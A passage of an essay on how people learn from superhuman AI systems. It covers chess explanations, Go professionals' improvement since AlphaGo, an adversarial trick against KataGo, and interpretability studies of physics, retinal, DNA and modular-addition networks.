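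Other researchers have tried to put a chess program's advantage into words without looking inside the program. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write short programs that each check a position for one feature, such as a dangerous passed pawn (a pawn with no enemy pawn in its way). They kept the features that turned up more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Their system, BinProp, explains why one move is better than another by picking the features that best separate the resulting positions. A language model then turns those features into sentences.

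Press and Golubev tested the explanations on three types of new positions: some that came after the better move, some that came after the worse one, and some where the better move was played but the advantage was then lost. Each explanation's score was its lowest accuracy across the three types. When they simply asked Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for general features, it averaged 3.1%. Many of the features models proposed were trivial, such as White's queen being on d1 and Black's on a5. With BinProp, Fable 5 reached 29.6%, the best result of the eight models tested.

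That is a large improvement, but tossing a coin for each position would average about 35% on the same measure. The comparison is a little harsh, because a rule about the board tends to give the same answer for similar positions, and the third type of position is deliberately similar to the first. Still, most of these written explanations missed what made the move good. But the features were better than the average suggests. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best of the features that the eight models had selected for each position, the score rose to 66%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing which idea applied, which the grandmasters had also found hard.

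Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the ones the models gave when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, but the confidence interval ran from 49% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance. The players only judged the explanations, and nobody tested whether reading them improved the players' chess. Press and Golubev cite a more demanding test by Cui and colleagues (2026), in which people received written plans based on an engine's lines and had to apply them when the opponent replied differently.

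## Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for about nine years. They learn from the moves a program plays and the numbers it gives for each position, and almost never look at its internals. If this works well enough, reading internals adds less, at least in fields where people can safely consult the machine.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. One of its moves was so strange that the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

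### How much professionals improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, a free superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's:

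quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move leads to a 52% chance of winning and the player's to 49.5%, the player's move has a quality of 97.5%. Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. When the same players are compared at the same stage of the game, the average gain was about 0.6 percentage points.

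To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not played before in the database, and subtracted its move number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 therefore scored 50. This score tends to fall over time as the database grows, but it jumped after AlphaGo. The new moves also got better. Before 2016, players lost 0.61 more points on new moves than on other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 more.

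Most of the improvement must have come from moves other than the novel ones, although the paper's title suggests that novelty explains it. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, and that move's 1.1-point improvement accounts for about 3% of the total gain over 60 moves. Trying new ideas may still have helped players find better moves later in the game, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

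A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these data show a minimal effect on human performance. A rough calculation gives this view some support. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain adds up to about 18 points of win probability. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), Korean professionals lost an average of 3.5 points per move and made about 108 moves each per game, for a total loss of 378 points. The total can exceed 100 because the opponent's mistakes keep giving points back. If the improvement was confined to the opening, players closed only about 5% of the gap.

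This figure is crude, because the two studies used different programs to score the moves and a win rate isn't a simple measure of skill. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues that gives a higher estimate of the gain. In that study, move quality rose by half a point within a year of the first free program and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Two points on each of 30 moves would close about 16% of the gap. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

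### Whether they just copied the openings

Professionals copied a good deal from Go programs. They used to think it was a mistake to invade the opponent's corner very early in the game, but programs often did it and now people do too. A player can learn such an idea from a handful of games. The share of human moves that match what a program would play also rose steeply after free programs appeared in 2017.

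Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain all of the improvement:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the database had played. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where players couldn't have memorised the whole game so far.
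- Quality rose for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, which would have interrupted a memorised sequence.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the change. Human play after 2016 still looked more novel.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which players reproduce a program's game from the first move. They are weaker evidence against copying parts of a game, because a player can memorise a sequence for one corner and use it on a board where the other three corners are new. A player who plays a program's second choice from memory also counts as differing from it. So the professionals learned something more flexible than a list of games, but nobody has measured how much of the gain came from understanding and how much from memorised sequences.

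### Moves alone, or moves with evaluations

AlphaGo's developers published its games, but players couldn't use it to analyze their own positions. Leela Zero, a free program released on 25 October 2017, made this possible. For any move a player wanted to try, Leela Zero and the tools that followed gave a win rate and showed how the game would probably continue.

The 2020 study used this 19-month gap to compare the two ways of learning. It covered 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Their play barely improved while they had only AlphaGo's moves to study, but improved markedly once they had the free programs. The gain was in the first 50 moves of each game. There was no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, where professionals make their largest mistakes.

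Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve, while their colleagues did. Those in service may also have had less time for Go of any kind, but the difference makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to a general trend.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning process and not from its actions alone. This slightly overstates what the programs reveal. A win rate and a line of play show that a move is good and what happens next, but players have to work out why. The free programs also let people practice with feedback by testing their own moves as often as they liked. The study can't separate the value of seeing continuations from the value of unlimited practice, and players may have needed more than 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

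### More complicated games

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of positions that players choose, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. Two of these are strongly linked if a randomly placed stone tends to change KataGo's forecast of who will own both. The team then calculated the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. It is 0.1 for two groups joined by a link of strength 0.1, and 0.2 for three groups all linked to one another at that strength.

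Professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled at once than those who played between 2000 and 2015, and they are now close to Leela Zero on this measure. AlphaGo can't be the only reason, because the rise began after 2008, when programs were much weaker than professionals. The rise was steepest around AlphaGo's victory. The level peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled higher than before.

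Professionals' error rates in evenly balanced positions still climb steadily through the late middle game, while those of strong programs seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues infer that players have learned to enter more complicated positions but still find them hard to handle. This fits the 2020 finding that the improvement stopped around move 50. Openings are similar from game to game, so players are likely to use what they learn at home. Later positions vary far more and require more calculation.

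### How far ahead the programs are

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. The exact odds are unreliable because programs get such ratings by playing other programs.

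A match in Seoul in July 2026 shows the gap more concretely. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he thought, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* report *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Beats the AI KataGo* (2026). *Ten Years after AlphaGo, AI and Humans Meet Again* (Jung Myung-jin, 2026) reports that he had prepared for more than a month.

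Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top Player Beats AI* (2026) puts his starting lead in the last game at 18.5 points, so KataGo won back 7 points in that game and about 14 in the one before. People in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a good result for him, because KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals given the same handicap.

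He tried to avoid fighting, the part of the game that people understand least. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he kept to quiet territorial play until he was well ahead. The *Yangcheng Evening News* explains that when a program starts a fight or ignores a group in danger, a human opponent has to assume it has an answer ready, so the best players try not to fight it at all.

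Shin doesn't think he beat the AI. In an interview with Kim Eun-young, *Not Beating AI but Narrowing the Gap* (2026), he said that a person playing their best can hardly hold out in an even game. But he came away convinced that people can narrow the gap, and he stressed that they should try to understand AI instead of imitating it. Ke Jie, who was world number one when he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, was gloomier at the time. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

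Lee Sedol now calls the difference between himself and Shin "heaven and earth". In *AI's Advance since AlphaGo* (Jang Min-kwon, 2026), he cites Go as evidence that people's abilities improve quickly as they understand and learn from AI. Lee is well placed to judge, but Shin might have been the stronger player even without Go programs.

### A weakness that one person could exploit

In one case a person learned almost everything there was to learn from a program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program solely to find ways of beating KataGo. The program exploited a flaw in KataGo, which misjudges the safety of its own stones when they form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the program and, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest program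 available on a popular Go server.

The attack has only a few steps:

1. Place a small group of stones and let the program surround it, so that the program's own stones form a ring.
2. Loosely surround the ring from outside.
3. Secure enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will win the game.
4. Close in. The program often fails to defend until it can no longer save the ring.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't win. He won one game against the customised program after giving it a nine-stone handicap. An amateur would normally expect to win almost none of these games, so even if the attacking program had a perfect record, 14 wins out of 15 would close about 93% of the gap between an amateur's usual results and the program's.

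This knowledge was easy to transfer because it is brief and anyone can check it by playing a game. It also requires little calculation. The attacker mostly has to surround a ring of stones slowly enough that the program doesn't react, and a strong amateur already knows how to surround stones. Professionals trying to learn KataGo's middle game have none of these advantages. But Pelrine learned about a flaw in one family of programs, which is much less than learning to play Go as well as they do. The attack would fail against a human who noticed the danger and saved the ring.

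The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against an updated KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The new attack used a larger, more oblong ring. It won less often than the original attack did against the undefended program, so the extra training helped somewhat.

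### What players gained without reading internals

Go professionals improved using only a machine's moves, win rates and expected continuations, and they play their tournament games without the machine, so the skill is their own. Anyone who proposes teaching experts from a machine's internals therefore has to show that this adds something to good outputs. No experiment has directly compared teaching from internals with teaching from outputs. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internals to pick a dozen or so puzzles for each chess grandmaster, while Go players have been able to query their programs without limit for years.

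Studying a Go program's internals seems most likely to help professionals in the middle game, where they have learned least from its outputs. Grouping positions that share an idea, as Schut and colleagues did for chess, might help, though nobody seems to have tried it with Go professionals.

The Go players' method also requires a deployed machine. They repeatedly enter their own positions into the program and act on its output. This is safe with a program that only plays Go, but microscope AI is supposed to avoid this kind of contact with a model that might mislead people. The players also have to take most of the output on trust, since they often can't tell why a move is good until they have lost a game to it.

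AI's rise was hard on some players. *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo* (Yeon Ji-an, 2026) reports that Lee's decision to retire in 2019 had a lot to do with how AI had changed the meaning of his profession. Constant access also makes it tempting to use the machine instead of learning from it. In 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly consulted a program during an online tournament match. By copying its advice, she lost an average of only 1.02 points of win probability per move over her first 50 moves, compared with 2.35 in her other games.

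## Scientific models read for discoveries

Go players can learn from a program's moves because they want better moves. Scientists usually want an explanation that a model's output doesn't contain. A network can predict where Mars will be next month without revealing the force that keeps it in orbit, or detect a disease without showing what the disease does to the body.

Some researchers have therefore looked inside predictive networks for statements about nature that people can use by themselves. The networks were trained on the orbits of planets, photographs of the eye and DNA from blood. The value of each statement depends on whether it was new, whether it holds when nobody runs the network, and how much of the network's accuracy it keeps.

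### A force law from the orbits of planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network to simulate the solar system and then extracted Newton's law of gravity from it. Their NASA data covered 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals for 33 years. They trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

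The network had to predict each body's acceleration. For every pair of bodies, one part of it took the distance and direction between them, plus one adjustable number for each body, and computed three numbers, one for each dimension of space. The simulator added up these results for each body and divided the total by that body's adjustable number, m:

acceleration = (sum of the results for all pairs that include the body) / m

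Training fitted the weights and the adjustable numbers together. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a physicist can read m as the body's mass and the result for each pair of bodies as the force between them. Nobody supplied the network with the masses or the rule for how the force depends on distance.

Lemos and colleagues then looked for a formula that could replace the part of the network that computed forces. They used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. Suppose the force between two objects is 36 at a distance of 1, 9 at a distance of 2, and 4 at a distance of 3. If r is the distance, the formula 36 / r gives 36, 18 and 12, so it fits only the first number, while 36 / (r × r) fits all three. A program can find the second formula by trying combinations of symbols, but the number of combinations grows quickly as formulas get longer.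 Ten symbols can form ten billion different strings of length ten.

The search program had 500 examples of forces the network had computed. It could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it scored each formula by how much the error fell for each bit of extra complexity. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the best was

Fₓ = −G × m₁ × m₂ × x / r³

Fₓ is the force in one dimension, x is the separation in that dimension, r is the distance, and G is a constant that the program also had to find. Combining all three dimensions gives a force of G × m₁ × m₂ / r², which is Newton's law.

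The formula-search program could not easily have worked directly from the orbits. The data show only how each body accelerates, which is the combined effect of 30 others with unknown masses. Training a network on such data is fast because the direction to shift every weight can be calculated. A search through formulas has no such calculation to direct it, so it helps to reduce the problem first to the force between two bodies.

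The formula was more accurate than the network. The network's predicted orbits began to drift after several months, because it was trained to predict only half an hour ahead and small errors build up. Its estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The new predictions were about as good as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

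Unlike the insurance costs in Eshbaugh's experiment, gravity follows a simple law, so this formula left out only the network's error. Anyone who learns the formula can use it without the network, including on problems unlike the training data, where the network would fail.

### What the physicists had already put in

Every physicist knew this law already, and Lemos and colleagues present their result as a check that the method works. They also stress that it depended on assumptions they had built into the simulator:

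- Dividing by m imposes Newton's second law.
- The simulator made the force on one body in a pair the exact opposite of the force on the other, which is Newton's third law.
- Forces from different bodies simply add up.
- The network received only the separations between bodies, and the researchers rotated the whole solar system at random during training, so that the law would be the same everywhere and in every direction.
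- The network worked with logarithms of distance and force, which made it easier to handle both moons close to their planets and planets billions of kilometres apart.

An earlier version of the method, in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019), already relied on matching parts of the network to forces and their sum. The researchers knew where to find the force because they had designed part of the network to represent it. Similarly, experts had supplied most of what made Shapiro's chess rules work.

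A network without such a place may not compute a force at all. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Vafa and colleagues that models can usually predict planetary positions perfectly. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can make accurate predictions without learning Newtonian mechanics. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets fairly well by combining circular motions, with no idea of gravity, so someone who studied their method would learn about circles but not about gravity.

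*From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on using AI for scientific discovery, says the gap between prediction and explanation is starkest in models that learn physics. It also objects more generally that interpretability research interprets the model rather than the world. A correct account of a network is a discovery about nature only if the network's method matches how nature works, and good predictions don't guarantee that.

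### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Eye doctors often photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they didn't know that men's and women's retinas looked different. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) write in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that this result captivated many ophthalmologists.

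AUC (also written AUROC) stands for "area under the curve". Here it is the chance that the model's scores correctly rank a man and a woman picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.97 therefore means that the model ranks 97% of such pairs correctly, not that it classifies 97% of photographs correctly.

The same network could estimate a patient's age to within 3.3 years on average and systolic blood pressure to within about 11 millimetres of mercury. It could also identify smokers with an AUC of 0.71. Its ability to predict sex was the surprising result, because doctors would expect age and blood pressure to affect the retina.

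Dieck and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues then trained a network on 84,743 photographs, using software that requires no programming (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021). The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from a different eye clinic, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. The study replicated the effect, but part of what the network had learned didn't carry over to the other clinic's patients.

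On the clinic's photographs, the network classified 85.4% of healthy eyes correctly but only 69.4% of those with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina where vision is sharpest. Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network used the fovea. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Munk and colleagues found their network relied instead on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Both groups may be right, because two networks can do the same job in different ways.

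Neither finding would help a doctor much. A *heat map*, the usual tool for this kind of work, colours a picture according to how strongly each part affected the network's answer, so it shows where to look but not what to look for. Orgad and colleagues make the same complaint about medical AI in general, arguing that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, not which pixels activate. The chick-sexing novices learned so quickly because their instruction sheet gave both the location and the shape.

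### Teaching the difference to eye doctors

In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina. They studied images showing what had influenced the network and wrote down 14 ways in which male and female retinas might differ. They then measured these differences in other photographs without relying on the network. Nine of the 14 showed up in one set of photographs, and five of those nine showed up again in another.

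On average, the blood vessels in male eyes are longer and have more branches and branching points. They also cover more of the upper retina on the side nearer the temple, and the area around the optic disc is darker. These findings describe eyes, so they would remain true without the network. Repeating the measurements mattered because testing 14 guesses gives a good chance of finding at least one difference by luck.

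The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they did no better than guessing, and no better than people with no experience of eyes. Afterwards their scores were more than two standard deviations higher, a very large effect. These doctors had spent years looking at the retinas of patients whose sex they knew without picking up the difference, so a little extra practice is unlikely to explain the gain.

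This is one of the clearest successes among attempts to learn from a network's workings. The knowledge was new to the doctors, it came in words that other people could check, and the doctors could use it without the machine. But an effect size compares the gain with how much people's scores vary, so it doesn't show how close the doctors came to the network's performance.

The five features probably don't account for everything the network uses. They are average differences, so many women must have longer retinal vessels than many men. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a 2026 Japanese study, still calls the features behind the networks' accuracy elusive, even after researchers have tried heat maps and direct measurements.

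Doctors can learn a patient's sex without a retinal photograph, so the practical value lies in the method. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied similar tools to diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the retina. Doctors currently ignore sex when they diagnose and treat it, except during pregnancy. The team chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women matched in age, ethnicity and severity of the disease. Without this matching, a difference in age or severity between the groups could be mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

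### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported a finding that could matter more to patients. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire describes how its researchers studied Pleiades, a network that the company Prima Mente had built to detect diseases of the brain from blood samples. (A biomarker is something measurable in the body that indicates a disease.)

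Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood. Some of this DNA carries small chemical tags called methyl groups, which affect how active a gene is and differ between cell types. Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, learned from sequences of DNA letters and methyl groups, first by predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model does. Prima Mente then added a classifier that combines Pleiades's activations for a patient's DNA fragments into one prediction. The company trained the classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

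Goodfire expected methyl groups to be the main signal because earlier research had linked them to Alzheimer's. Simple probes showed that Pleiades's last layer contained information about both methyl groups and fragment length. To find out which of the two the classifier used, Goodfire trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

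In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath explains that networks often represent a quantity as a smooth curve through their activations, and that each feature from a sparse autoencoder picks out only a patch of the curve. This would explain why one quantity took up nine features. The researchers found such a curve for fragment length in Pleiades. It had a distinctive shape at certain lengths, including 167 letters. That is roughly the length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools on which cells store it, plus the stretch linking that spool to the next.

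The result was therefore a short suggestion to look at the lengths of the fragments. The discovery was that a known kind of measurement could be applied to another disease. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

### How well the simple test works

Goodfire tested the idea without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 measurements per person. They redrew the training group at random 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 of the draws. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these measurements into a probability, then classified 25 people from a separate study.

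They built similar classifiers from methyl groups and from estimates of which types of cell the DNA had come from.

| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methyl groups | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best by itself, but the intervals overlap so much that this comparison is far from settled. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.08. The new group differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, which is encouraging because a chance result would be less likely to hold up in such a different group. The combined classifier's AUC on patients with Parkinson's disease was 0.51, close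 to chance, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

It is unknown how much of Pleiades's accuracy the simple test keeps. Goodfire describes the full model only as comparable to the leading protein tests. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein biomarkers. Those figures cover two diseases and use a different measure from the simple test's score, so subtracting that score from them would be meaningless.

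Even a score for Pleiades on the same 25 people would give only a very rough estimate of how much of its advantage over guessing the simple test keeps. If Pleiades scored 0.90, it would be 0.40 above guessing. The simple test is 0.28 above guessing, so it would keep 70% of the advantage, but the confidence interval would run from 15% to more than 100%.

The report calls the work an early proof of concept and says that validation in larger groups is under way. Goodfire later made a bolder claim in *Life Sciences*, a page about its work in biology, which presents the result as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). No independent group seems to have tested the finding yet, and both companies have a commercial interest in it. Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer and, as Goodfire explains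 elsewhere, needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could run experiments and seek approval from US regulators.

Very little knowledge came out of Pleiades. The researchers got the idea of looking at fragment length from the model, along with some useful cut-offs, but they had to choose the statistics themselves, and the weights in the final test came from patients' data. A statistician who had thought of trying fragment length could have built much the same test without the model. The hint still had some value, because there are many possible signals in blood and experiments are expensive. Goodfire calls this use of interpretability "hypothesis triage", which seems about right.

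The researchers also got this hint without anyone relying on the model's diagnoses. In that respect the work fits microscope AI well, although Prima Mente built Pleiades intending to use it.

### Explanations that fit a random network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures so many points that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. Most of its popular methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random.

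Goodfire used both of those methods. A probe might well find fragment length even in an untrained network, because a longer fragment is a longer input. Repeating the whole analysis on a copy of Pleiades with random weights would help test this. If fragment length ranked first again, the result would be due to the method rather than to what the model had learned.

The large number of measurements is a similar worry. Even if none of the 2,478 had anything to do with Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Goodfire's repeated draws offer some protection, but the 25 new people are a better safeguard. The draws all come from the same 81 people, so a coincidence in that group would show up in most draws.

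*DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper about predicting how well chemicals dissolve, uses a language model to turn the predictor's calculations into a written explanation. The language model's training already covers a lot of chemistry, so it could produce a convincing explanation without using those calculations. To test for this, the researchers generated 30 pairs of explanations, one from the trained predictor and one from a version with random weights, with otherwise identical instructions. The two agreed very little, so the language model was using the evidence it received. This doesn't show that the explanations were correct, because the language model could still have interpreted the evidence wrongly.

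An explanation can also describe the network accurately and still be wrong about nature. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict Alzheimer's because of how people collected the data. For instance, if one clinic let its blood samples stand longer before processing them, the DNA might differ for that reason alone. A network would learn this difference as readily as a biological one, and a perfect explanation of the network would include it.

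The opposite mistake, being wrong about the model but right about the world, does less harm. If Goodfire was wrong that the Pleiades classifier used fragment length, but fragment length still detects Alzheimer's in thousands of new patients, doctors will have a useful test anyway. Delavari's group didn't have to prove that their network measured the length of blood vessels, because they could measure the vessels directly. For someone who wants to learn about the world, testing a finding on new data therefore matters more than showing that the model used it. Someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour still needs to know what the model itself is doing.

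### When there is no short statement

All three projects ended with something brief: a formula, five differences between retinas, and a hint about DNA. Some networks may not contain anything that compact. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl title their section on interpreting models "Lost in translation". The phrase fits the retinal networks, because people can state a few of the differences but can't yet explain the networks' full accuracy. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* points out that an explanation has to be simpler than the system it explains, or it just restates the predictor. If a phenomenon depends on thousands of small influences, any explanation short enough to learn will leave most of them out.

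Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Krenn finds the prospect unacceptable because he sees understanding as the whole goal of physics. But he thinks tools, perhaps including other AI systems, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

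Huckins considers whether scientists could learn from examples instead, as the chess grandmasters did, but doubts the method would work in science. There is no obvious scientific equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they couldn't explain to their colleagues. The second reason is strong, because a physicist has to state a law to publish it, whereas a doctor who can't say why a scan looks wrong may still help a patient.

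The first point seems less true of medicine. A photograph of a retina with a known answer works much like a chess puzzle, and hospitals have millions of them. Doctors could practise on the pictures a network finds most informative, even before anyone had put the difference into words. If the doctors improved, researchers could ask them what they were looking at, as Biederman did with the chick sexer.

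## Networks taken apart and written down

The studies of retinas and blood DNA each took only a few hints from a large network. Other researchers have tried to write out a network's whole method, or enough of it to replace part of the network, and then measured how much worse the replacement performs.

### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete accounts describes a small network that does addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 113 is subtracted from any total above 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

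Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The inputs represented numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 56 comes after 55. The network soon memorised the sums in its training data but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy on new sums, so the network must have learned a method, which Nanda worked out from its weights and activations.

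The network turns each number into a rotation. The number n becomes the angle w × n, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and the network represents that angle by its sine and cosine. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

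score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Adding 113 to a number turns it through exactly k full circles, back to the same place, so the network never has to subtract 113.

For 55 + 71 with k = 14, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. The number 55 lands at 293° and 71 at 287°. These angles add up to 580°, which is the same direction as 220°. The number 13 also lands at 220°, so it scores 1. Its neighbour 12 is 44.6° away and scores 0.71. But 21 lands only 3° away and scores 0.998, almost the same as 13.

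The network avoids such ties by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. With k = 35, for example, 21 lands almost opposite 13 and scores −0.99. If all five values counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 21 about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by putting pieces of it into the network and measuring the effect on the *loss*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer, averaged over many questions. A lower loss is better, and zero would mean the network was certain of every right answer.

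- A weighted sum of the five cosines matched 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Using that sum in place of the real scores cut the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse. Removing all the others cut the loss by 70%.
- A simple formula in one frequency closely matched 433 of the network's 512 neurons (the units in its middle layer). Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

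Méloux and colleagues say their warning about plausible explanations of random networks also applies to experiments like these, which change a network and watch the effect. Such a false result is unlikely here, because the network did worse than guessing when the researchers removed the part of the middle layer's output that carries the five frequencies, and better than before when they kept only that part.

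The written method therefore keeps all of the network's competence, and what it leaves out was slightly harmful, as with the formula for gravity. The method also helped people understand how networks learn. Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of it in earlier versions of the network and found that it had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass. The sudden jump in accuracy came after the 9,400th pass, when the network lost its memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe later research that explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising, and correctly predicted two variants of grokking.

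The method isn't useful to people for doing sums, though, because looking up sines and cosines is harder than the one subtraction it avoids. It also took a lot of manual work to find, and it doesn't describe every network that learns this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn either a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles reading a clock, or a "Pizza" algorithm, which is unfamiliar to people but still possible to follow.

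### Copying a digit classifier into a tree

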